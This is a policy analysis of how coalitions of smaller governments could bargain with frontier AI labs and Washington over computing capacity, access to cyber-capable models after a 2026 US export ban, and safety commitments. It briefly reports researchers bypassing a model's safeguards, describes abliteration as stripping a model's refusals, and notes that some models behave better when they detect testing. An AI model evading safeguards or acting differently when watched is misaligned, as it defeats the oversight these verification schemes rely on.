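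Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta were all well represented in Geneva. They want customers in smaller countries, so the meetings may be more useful for agreeing on common requirements than for passing resolutions. Costa Rica proposed that willing countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea. A company loses almost nothing by refusing one small country's paperwork. If sixty countries require the same paperwork, it has more to lose by refusing and only one set of forms to fill in.

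### Reserved computing capacity

No proposal for an AI equivalent of the satellite allotments has come close to adoption. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and computing access in developing countries. Brookings reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The fund would equal less than two days of that spending.

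The United States has rationed computing capacity by rule, but it set ceilings instead of guaranteeing shares. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips the middle tier, which included India, could import. Leicht was struck by how little the affected governments protested. In May the Trump administration scrapped the rule, and Leicht thinks its deal with the United Arab Emirates was the immediate reason. Under that deal the country could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to a local company and the rest to American ones.

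Europe has a reserved share of computing time that works. The EU helps pay for a network of supercomputers, receives time on each in proportion to its contribution, and gives some of it to start-ups and researchers. The Emirates and the EU got their shares by paying for the machines, which poor countries can't do.

Unlike an orbital position, a share of computing time can be divided, lent or rented out, but it loses value much faster. A right to 1,000 of today's chips would be worth little in five years, so a coalition should ask for a percentage of whatever capacity a supplier has at the time.

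### Whether to pool, hedge or align

Chatham House sets out four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share capabilities with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. It calls alignment the most coherent option for many of them. Alignment is fast, avoids the cost of duplicating American or Chinese technology, and suits countries that depend on one of the two for their security. The Emirates show that a junior partner can get a lot in return.

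But the Emirates had money and energy to trade, which most weak bargainers don't, and they bargained before committing. Britain and Japan committed without securing guarantees and were cut off in June. Chatham House therefore advises countries to get their access terms in writing when they align, including the conditions under which the other side may suspend access.

Leicht doubts that written terms would bind the current American administration. He says the June order cut off foreigners as a side effect of a domestic worry. If he is right, showing Washington how much it would lose by cutting off its allies would not have helped, because nobody there was considering the loss. He still thinks access deals are the best available option. Brookings is more hopeful that allies can preserve a choice of suppliers, but it expects this to take years, and American and Chinese products are becoming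 harder to replace in the meantime.

For most governments, hedging looks like the safest of these strategies, since it doesn't depend on predicting Washington. But it takes experts who can run and compare several systems, which is why Chatham House recommends it for countries like Japan and Singapore. A coalition could supply those experts to members that can't afford their own, and Washington would have less reason to punish that than a threat over chips.

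The table gives the status of each lever as of December 2026. The last column is partly guesswork, since few coalitions have tried any of these levers.

| Lever | Who holds it | Is its condition met? | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chip machines and memory | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Partly. Labs can't replace them, but would feel the loss slowly | Loss of American parts and chips, tariffs, pressure through security ties |
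| Withholding sites and energy | Gulf states, Norway, Australia, Canada | No. Labs can build elsewhere | Little from labs, limits on chip exports from Washington |
| Restricting or taxing a market | Mainly the EU | Partly. The market is large, but members disagree | Tariffs, suspended trade talks |
| Withholding text | Authors and news publishers | Yes for pirated copies and fresh news, doubtful for books a lab buys | Labs drop the publisher or sign its rivals |
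| Switching to open-weight models | Anyone with enough computers | Yes for ordinary work, less so for cyber defence | Exclusion from US-led projects |
| Building a joint frontier model | EU, Canada, Australia, perhaps others | No. They have neither the money nor secure chips | Chip controls, side deals with members |
| Buying together | Any group of governments | No. None has committed a volume | Trade complaints if it shuts out American suppliers |
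| Voting at the UN | Group of 77 | No. The United States loses little by refusing | Absence from the talks |
| Reserving computing capacity | Those who pay for or host it | Only for them | Conditions on chip licences |

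## Negotiating access to frontier models

In 2026 governments around the world wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human specialists. American companies got access first, and most other countries waited for months. In June the G7 discussed a joint scheme to give allies access, but nothing public came of it. Governments that got early access did so through separate arrangements.

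### Who got in before June

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It thought the model too dangerous to sell openly, so it gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others. Participants shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

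US agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the institute published an evaluation in April. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) pointed out on 3 June that most other governments and central banks had none. By then OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to OpenAI's cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the EU said that Anthropic had offered it Mythos after talks.

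Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June. Many ran power, water, health or communications services, and each had to meet security requirements first. Europe's banks were still waiting for access two weeks later. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which labs could voluntarily give the US government new models up to 30 days before release.

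### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The US order reached Anthropic on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

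The G7 leaders met the following Monday in the French resort of Évian. At the opening dinner, delegates asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders' joint statement on Wednesday promised closer cooperation on AI, but the group has no formal powers (the Danish newspaper B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the Europeans had been trying to join a conversation between the White House and one company, and that nothing conclusive came of it.

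Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that US officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so ordinary customers bear part of the burden of meeting the officials' concerns.

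According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments to the US government:

- early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a common standard for the industry

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them US organisations. He lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

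### What became of the "trusted partners"

The allies made little progress by raising the subject elsewhere. NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, while European governments were openly demanding access to Mythos. Stanciuc (2026) reported beforehand in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the official programme would barely mention the subject.

Later that month the White House began to decide who could use the labs' new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described reports that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would have one government body make these decisions. The White House said participation was voluntary.

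In early August the main labs agreed to a framework for government review of new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration refused to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

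The phrase stayed in use, but apparently not with the meaning the allies had given it. At Évian it meant friends of the United States whom a ban would not affect, but by August it meant whoever Washington allowed to see a model before general release. A G7 government could have quietly joined the list, but without published criteria it has no grounds for complaint if Washington removes it.

### Did asking together help?

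| Who | First access to a Mythos model | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven American partners and more than 40 others | April | Anthropic chose them |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | April | Its own arrangement with Anthropic |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | From June | Anthropic chose them after working with the US government |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | By 10 September | Months of talks between the EU and Anthropic |
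| Other security teams that qualify | From October | They apply individually |

The new classifier and the four commitments explain the end of the ban better than pressure from the allies does. The allies raised the ban with the responsible minister within three days, and it lasted only 18 days, but their own organisations waited longer than American ones to get Mythos 5 back. If the allies had ended the ban, their organisations should have regained access at least as early.

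The EU comes closest to a coalition of the cases in the table, because it negotiated once for 27 countries. It still waited three months for Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI's example may have made it harder for Anthropic to hold out. But Anthropic had said in June that it meant to expand much further abroad, so the EU would probably have gained some of this access anyway. The access is also limited, since ENISA received the model for testing and a Polish grid operator can't use it on its own systems as a result.

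Britain had the shortest wait for access. Its institute employs people who can test frontier models, which labs find useful, and few other governments could offer anything similar. But Britain's access still depended on Washington. In October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American labs not to give the institute new models before release and had then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

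None of these gains can be traced to a joint demand. But no group of governments seems to have written down such a demand, named its members or said what it would do if Washington refused. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how allies fare without a coalition than of how a well-prepared one would do.

### What a lab can grant and what only Washington can

A lab can set its prices, reserve computing capacity, keep old models running and choose which partners to propose. Only the US government can approve those partners, exempt a country from an export order, or promise to warn allies before issuing one. A coalition that wants protection from a repeat of June has to negotiate with both.

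A lab can at least promise to resist a government order to suspend service. Microsoft pledged in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. RUSI cites the pledge as an attempt to reassure Brussels. A lawsuit might not have helped much in June, because 18 days is a short time for a court case, though a judge can suspend an order faster than that. Labs are also unlikely to risk storing their model weights abroad for customers' benefit.

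The labs are themselves in a weak position with Washington. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and RUSI argues that without a shared standard each lab has to negotiate its terms alone. Oil companies were in a similar position in 1970, when Libya could single out Occidental. OpenAI accepted government vetting of the first users of GPT-5.6 in June but said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic wants Congress or regulators to replace ad hoc decisions with published rules.

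Labs and foreign buyers both want a predictable process, and a coalition could ask the labs to argue for its members when negotiating with Washington. A lab that did so would lose some goodwill but spend little money. None of Anthropic's four commitments in June concerned users abroad.

Governments also need something to offer Washington. In early July an EU delegation was there to discuss a future dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The Commission's spokesman said that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. That is reasonable, but it rules out the EU's strongest source of leverage, so its members would have to find another.

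### Terms worth asking for

| Term | What it costs the lab | Who can grant it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the lab withdraws a model | Little, if it had no such plans | Lab | A court or arbitrator |
| Notice before a government cut-off | Nothing | Washington | Nobody. Members can only respond in kind |
| Continuity for hospitals and power grids | Computers and staff to keep an older model running | Lab, unless an order covers that model too | A court, if the contract sets penalties |
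| Equal treatment among members | Little, until it wants to favour one | Lab for price, Washington for approval | Members, by showing one another their offers |
| Defensive use first | Staff to vet users, and later sales to everyone else | Lab, with Washington's approval | Members, by comparing dates |
| Lower price | Every pound that members save | Lab | A court |
| Reserved capacity | What the next customers would have paid | Lab | A court, using records of delays and refusals |

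A lab cannot promise customers more notice of a government order than it gets itself. Anthropic got none in June, so a notice clause would not have helped. A year's notice of the lab's own decisions, such as retiring a model, is still worth asking for. For government orders, the contract can require the lab to tell customers within an hour and refund what they have prepaid. Supply contracts usually excuse a company when a government order prevents it from performing, so the contract has to state the refund explicitly.

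**Continuity.** The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a hospital that could switch to one would have lost relatively little. A good clause would keep the previous model available for at least a year after each new release. The hospital should also rehearse the switch and keep an open-weight model ready in case an order covers everything a lab sells.

Members can also prepare for access to be only partly restored. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that the US government had approved. If a member's grid operators have already passed the lab's security checks, the government has one less reason to delay their access.

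To treat members equally, the lab should submit all their names for approval together. But it should be able to serve each member as soon as Washington approves it, because otherwise Washington could hold up nine countries by refusing one.

Anthropic already gives defensive users access first, but the way it chooses them favours large countries and companies. It estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so even an attack on its whole power grid would fall far short of that. A coalition of small states could ask Anthropic to consider the share of a country's population at risk rather than the number of people.

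Access is also less useful to a defender who can't act on what the model finds. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and RUSI worries that attention to frontier models may distract from basic measures such as proper log-ins. A small ministry may gain more from help with repairs than from earlier access.

Permission to use a frontier model matters more than its price. At Mythos Preview's rates, a ministry that had the model read 2 billion tokens and write 100 million would pay $62,500. A coalition that used its leverage to get a discount would therefore save its members very little.

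Reserved capacity could matter more as demand grows. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and a week later began charging extra. A coalition should ask for a guaranteed response time or number of tokens a day, because a promise of priority is hard to enforce.

Chatham House suggests that a bloc seeking such terms can appeal to a lab's interest in keeping customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. The strength of that appeal depends on how much business the lab does abroad, and RUSI notes that the labs don't publish those figures.

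### Ten governments and four private offers

The buying-off rule from earlier needs one change for AI models, because a lab can offer a defector early access, which costs the lab far less than it is worth to the defector. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose ten governments jointly ask a lab for notice, continuity and reserved capacity. The terms are worth £10 million to each government and would cost the lab £30 million in total. As before, the lab must win over four members to defeat the group. Doing so with cash would cost just over £40 million, so the lab would do better to accept the group's terms.

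Now suppose the lab can offer early access to its next model, which is worth £12 million to a government and costs the lab £1 million in vetting and support. It can win over four members for £4 million. Deposits help, but they have to be large:

| What the lab offers four members | Deposit that each loses by leaving | Total cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | None | Just over £40m |
| Early access | None | £4m |
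| Early access and cash | £5m | Just over £16m |
| Early access and cash | £10m | Just over £36m |

Only the £10 million deposit makes the side deals dearer than the £30 million that the group's terms would cost.

The group can get a similar result without deposits by asking for early access for all ten members from the start. The joint terms are then worth £22 million to each member and cost the lab £40 million. To persuade a member to leave, the lab must offer more than £22 million in value, so it has to add just over £10 million in cash to the early access. Four such deals cost just over £44 million, which is more than the joint terms, so the lab has no reason to offer them.

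The group is only narrowly protected against side deals. If early access cost the lab £2 million per government instead of £1 million, the joint terms would cost it £50 million and the side deals only £48 million. A deposit of £1 million from each member would then protect the group again. So before talks begin, members should work out which favour the lab could most cheaply do for one of them and include it in the joint demand.

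This doesn't work against Washington, which can approve four governments and leave out six without losing anything. A coalition can't prevent that, but it can reduce the harm. Members could agree that anyone who gets access will check the software that all ten rely on, such as a common hospital records system, and share what they find. The governments left out would then lose less by staying in the coalition. The lab and Washington would both have to permit this sharing, so the terms need to cover it too.

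### How the talks fail

A coalition is most likely to fail because it is unprepared when the other side needs something. The allies had one weekend between the order and the dinner in Évian, and most of the pressure on Washington ended when the controls did. To do better next time, a coalition needs a short text that its members have already approved and someone with authority to present it. A communiqué that promises cooperation but gives no names, dates or responsible official suggests that nobody had such a text.

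Negotiators can also spend their time arranging the talks themselves. Diplomats normally have to settle such details, but the EU delegation in Washington was still working out the scope, frequency and level of the dialogue days after American organisations had started using Mythos 5 again.

A government may also announce access that few people can use. If the announcement names only a testing agency, members should ask when a hospital will be able to log in and which model it will get. When ENISA's access became public in September, Mythos 5 was already three months old, and by 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so a three-month wait removes much of the advantage of using a frontier model, though less in cyber defence.

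Secrecy makes all of this harder to notice. Washington doesn't publish its list, so a government that gets onto it may keep quiet to protect its place, and the others will go on negotiating as if it had as much to lose as they do. The members should promise at the outset to tell one another when they apply and when they are approved. They can then record, for each new model, how many days each of them waited after the first American customer got access. If one member's wait suddenly falls and it can't explain why, it has probably made its own deal.

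## Negotiating safety terms with frontier labs

Allied governments asked in June for access to Anthropic's models, which the lab could give to some customers and refuse to others. A safer model protects everyone, including governments that stay out of a coalition, so a coalition for safety is harder to hold together. Groups of governments still got several frontier labs to sign safety promises in the autumn of 2026, but most of the promises are weak. The strictest terms so far come from the European Union, which can fine a lab that sells in its market.

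### What a member loses by leaving

Suppose ten governments ask a lab to let outside experts test every model before release, and the testing would be worth £10 million to each of them. A government that leaves the coalition still gets this benefit unless its departure makes the demand fail. If it puts the chance of that at one in five, it expects to lose £2 million by leaving, and any favour worth more will win it over. Early access to the next model, worth £12 million to a government in the earlier example, would be more than enough. A government loses more by leaving a coalition that bargains for access, because the lab can withhold the group's terms from anyone who has left.

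The bargain between a lab and a ministry can go unstated. A ministry that has just joined a lab's testing programme may find reasons not to sign the next joint statement, and outsiders could not tell why.

Members can protect themselves by asking for early access and outside testing as a package, and promising one another not to accept access without the testing. That promise is hard to keep for a government that needs a cyber model now to defend its power grid. The coalition may have to let members accept access for cyber defence without testing, and insist on the package only for other uses.

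Members can also free ride on each other's safety testing. Britain pays specialists to test frontier models, and every country that uses those models benefits. Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements predicts that a few countries will do the work and the others will have no reason to join them.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signatures. Eleven of the signatory countries are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the European Commission also signed.

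Reports of the number of signatories vary because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the list kept growing. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version had 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

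The Call makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

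The word "mandatory" is too strong, because the Call is a request to the companies and no signatory undertakes to pass a law. The Call also doesn't mention what the signatories would do if a lab refused. Together they had chip-making machines, sites for data centres and a large part of the European market, but they didn't make access to any of these depend on labs meeting the demands.

President Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That makes the third request the least promising. Governments could pursue it through the UN dialogue that all 193 members attended in July, which will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.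 But Washington ignored the July session and can ignore the next one just as easily.

### The Paris Call and its signatories

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was absent from the September appeal. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own meeting, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that around 50 people joined, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States didn't sign.

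The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs from the later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| List | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI |
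| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, without Sakana AI |

Nine is therefore the better count of governments, though the declaration is open to new signatures. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, may have dropped out or been left off by mistake. The Canadian list also names four research and policy groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

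The wording also changed. The Canadian text calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification.

Google, Meta and China stayed out. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on the Dutch list. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore are not on it. The governments that want safer models have split their bargaining power between two texts.

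### What the labs promised in Paris

| Subject | What the signatories accepted | What softens it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will implement "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down models, including during training and internal use | It covers only operations "within their control", and restrictions or pauses also count |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will disclose known risks and "support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
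| Incident reporting | All signatories recognise the value of stronger arrangements for sharing information on serious incidents | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Internal governance | Developers will work on a clear structure with independent oversight | No date and no standard |

Shutdown is the firmest of these promises because it covers models that a lab trains or uses but doesn't sell. But no lab promised to use the shutdown mechanism in any particular circumstances. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. The developers only acknowledge the risk from abliteration, which means editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

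The evaluation clause lets a lab continue whatever it was already doing. The incident clause does not require a lab to report anything.

All signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main such authority is American, and the American government didn't sign. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. This is probably the most useful promise, since anyone can check in a year whether the repository exists.

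The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. The text has no shared limits on risk, no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check compliance. An appeal that CeSIA had helped organise in September 2025 was much more demanding. It called for a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The defence of the Paris Call is that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have signed such a list in one afternoon, and that later negotiators can tighten a weak text.

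It is harder to show that the Paris Call influenced the labs at all. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, but the promise went further than anything in the Paris text, and more of the important labs made it than backed the Paris Call.

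The labs' home government has also obtained more precise terms. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House and the main labs agreed a joint commitment in September and set deadlines for it in December. Labs are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody knows what happens to a lab that misses a deadline. But the labs had already promised in Washington most of the outside evaluation they offered in Paris.

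Google did sign a third text in early December, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone. A coalition that measures success by the number of labs signing will tend to end up with texts whose force is similarly unclear.

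### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a lab can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, taking comments from around a thousand participants, including the labs. Of existing documents, it comes closest to detailed safety terms negotiated between weak bargainers and dominant suppliers.

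The code is much more specific than the Paris Call. A lab must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. After a serious incident, the lab has between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. It has two days if the model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights. The lab must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. These exceptions were probably among the concessions made to get labs to sign.

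Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing the code doesn't release a lab from the law. Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information. Google stayed out of the Paris Call but signed the code, a far more demanding text backed by law. Google may have had other reasons for either choice, but the pattern fits the bargaining theory. Refusing Macron had almost no consequences for Google, while refusing the code would have meant more work and more legal risk.

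The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a lab to withdraw one from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. No frontier lab seems to have paid such a fine by early December, four months after enforcement began, but Commission investigations often take years. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

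The Act has two weaknesses for anyone copying it. Its duties apply to models on the European market, and it is much less clear how far they apply to a model that a lab uses only for its own research. A large fine on an American lab could also bring the kind of retaliation that made Canada drop its technology tax. A first case over a missing report, with a modest penalty, would establish the power to enforce the Act more safely than a dispute over a whole model.

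### Who tests first

Governments that can't fine a lab depend on its goodwill for access to its models. In September the US government asked American labs to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. It soon dropped the request, so the institute lost little.

Who tests first matters because the time before a release is short. Suppose American agencies got a new model 30 days before release, the most that Trump's June order provides for, and kept it to themselves for three weeks. British testers would then have nine days to find a problem, report it and persuade the lab to fix it. Problems found after the release can still lead to better safeguards, but they can't delay the launch.

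Britain has no legal right to access the labs' models, so a coalition that relied on the institute for verification would depend on the labs' goodwill and Washington's tolerance. The coalition should ask each lab to publish a written commitment to give all its government testers access to a model on the same day. The US government might still object, but undoing a published arrangement would be more awkward for it than making a private request.

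### A treaty among middle powers

AI safety researchers have proposed a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Middle powers could start it without either superpower, and it would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would fix each step in advance, so that members acted together and shared the burden of any retaliation against them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

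The design addresses several problems that earlier coalitions faced. The entry threshold protects the first countries to sign, because they don't have to confront Washington or Beijing until enough others have joined. The trade restrictions give outsiders a reason to join, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. If a lab's sales roughly follow GDP, losing the members' markets would cost it about a fifth of its revenue, far more than any buyers' group could threaten.

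The population test would be hard to pass. On rough 2025 figures, the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control have about 15% of world GDP but only 6% of the population. Adding the rest of the EU brings them to about 25% and 9%. Adding India alone would then be enough to pass. Without India or China, the group would need something like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together.

The restrictions would also hurt the members, whose hospitals and companies would lose all the American models at once, while a lab would lose a fifth of its customers. Each member would be tempted to relax the ban quietly, so the threat might well fail Barrett's test of credibility. The Montreal Protocol's members had affordable substitutes for the chemicals they stopped trading. The substitutes here are open-weight models, but most of the best ones come from China, and the treaty would restrict those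 too.

The proposal cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as precedents for its trade controls. But Washington and Moscow backed both of those from the start, and the proposed treaty would be aimed at Washington and Beijing. The self-defence clause would probably deter many governments from signing, because most read the UN Charter as allowing force only against an armed attack.

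Even the proposal's supporters accept that it depends on timing. A superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may decide that a few years of isolation are worth it, so the treaty is weakest in the situation it exists to prevent. Its more useful parts are the entry threshold and the penalties agreed in advance. A coalition could attach both to something much less demanding, such as a common rule that members' public bodies will buy only from labs that report incidents.

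### Demands that a lab can accept and an outsider can check

As with access, members should ask for things that benefit them much more than they burden the lab. With safety terms, they also need to be able to tell whether the lab has complied.

| Demand | Main cost to the lab | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish which tests it ran, and who ran them, on the day of release | Staff time | Read the report |
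| Give evaluators the model while the lab runs its own tests | Support staff and some risk of leaks | Evaluators publish the date and what they could do |
| Report serious incidents within a fixed number of days | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits | Compare the reports with incidents that come out in other ways |
| Stage a shutdown drill every year | Some lost service | Observers watch and time it |
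| Stop training above an agreed capability | Its lead over its rivals | Inspect data centres, with the home government's consent |

A small change in a demand can greatly change its cost to the lab. Suppose a new model will earn £50 million a week. A rule that gives evaluators two weeks after the lab has finished its own tests costs the lab £100 million. If the evaluators work alongside the lab's testers instead, the rule may not delay the release or cost the lab any revenue.

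The last demand would protect people most, but a coalition of weak bargainers has almost no chance of winning it alone. Asking for it first would also let the other side make side deals while conceding little, as the Like-Minded Group found at Doha when it made a large demand and offered nothing in return.

Small countries can get the most from their limited bargaining power by asking a lab for what it already gives someone else. Signatories of the EU code write a report on each model for EU regulators, so sending a copy to Kenya or Singapore takes almost no extra work. A lab may object that the report contains secrets, in which case coalition members can ask for a version that their own regulators could safely hold. If forty governments make the same report a condition of selling to their public bodies, a lab would lose those sales by refusing to share a document it has already written.

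### Deciding who verifies

A lab that evaluates its own models has a reason to be generous. Private evaluators are more independent, but if the lab chooses and pays them, they may worry about losing the next contract. The coalition could approve a list of evaluators and have the labs pay into a common fund, which then assigns evaluators to models. A home government's agency has the best access and the legal power to demand it, but it may not share what it finds.

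Evaluators have to confirm that the lab sells the same model it submitted for testing. They can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and ask the lab to produce it again after release. The fingerprint doesn't cover the filters around a model, which a lab can change at any time, so someone has to repeat the important tests on the version customers use. Some models also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, which a contract can't prevent.

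Incidents are the hardest thing to verify because only the lab may know about them. The Paris Call governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which may do more for verification than any of the labs' promises. A penalty deters a lab only if the breach is likely enough to be found. Suppose hiding an incident saves a lab €5 million and the fine is €50 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is €2.5 million, so the lab gains by hiding the incident. If whistleblowers raise the chance to 20%, the expected fine is €10 million, and reporting costs less.

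### When a lab refuses

Meta lost little by refusing the EU code because it could keep selling in Europe. A coalition should agree before the talks on a penalty for refusal that every member would impose. Barring the lab from new public contracts is a credible threat if another good lab has accepted the terms, but most governments could not credibly threaten a nationwide ban. A lab can also refuse by withholding its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU, and countries with markets as small as Kenya's have to expect this.

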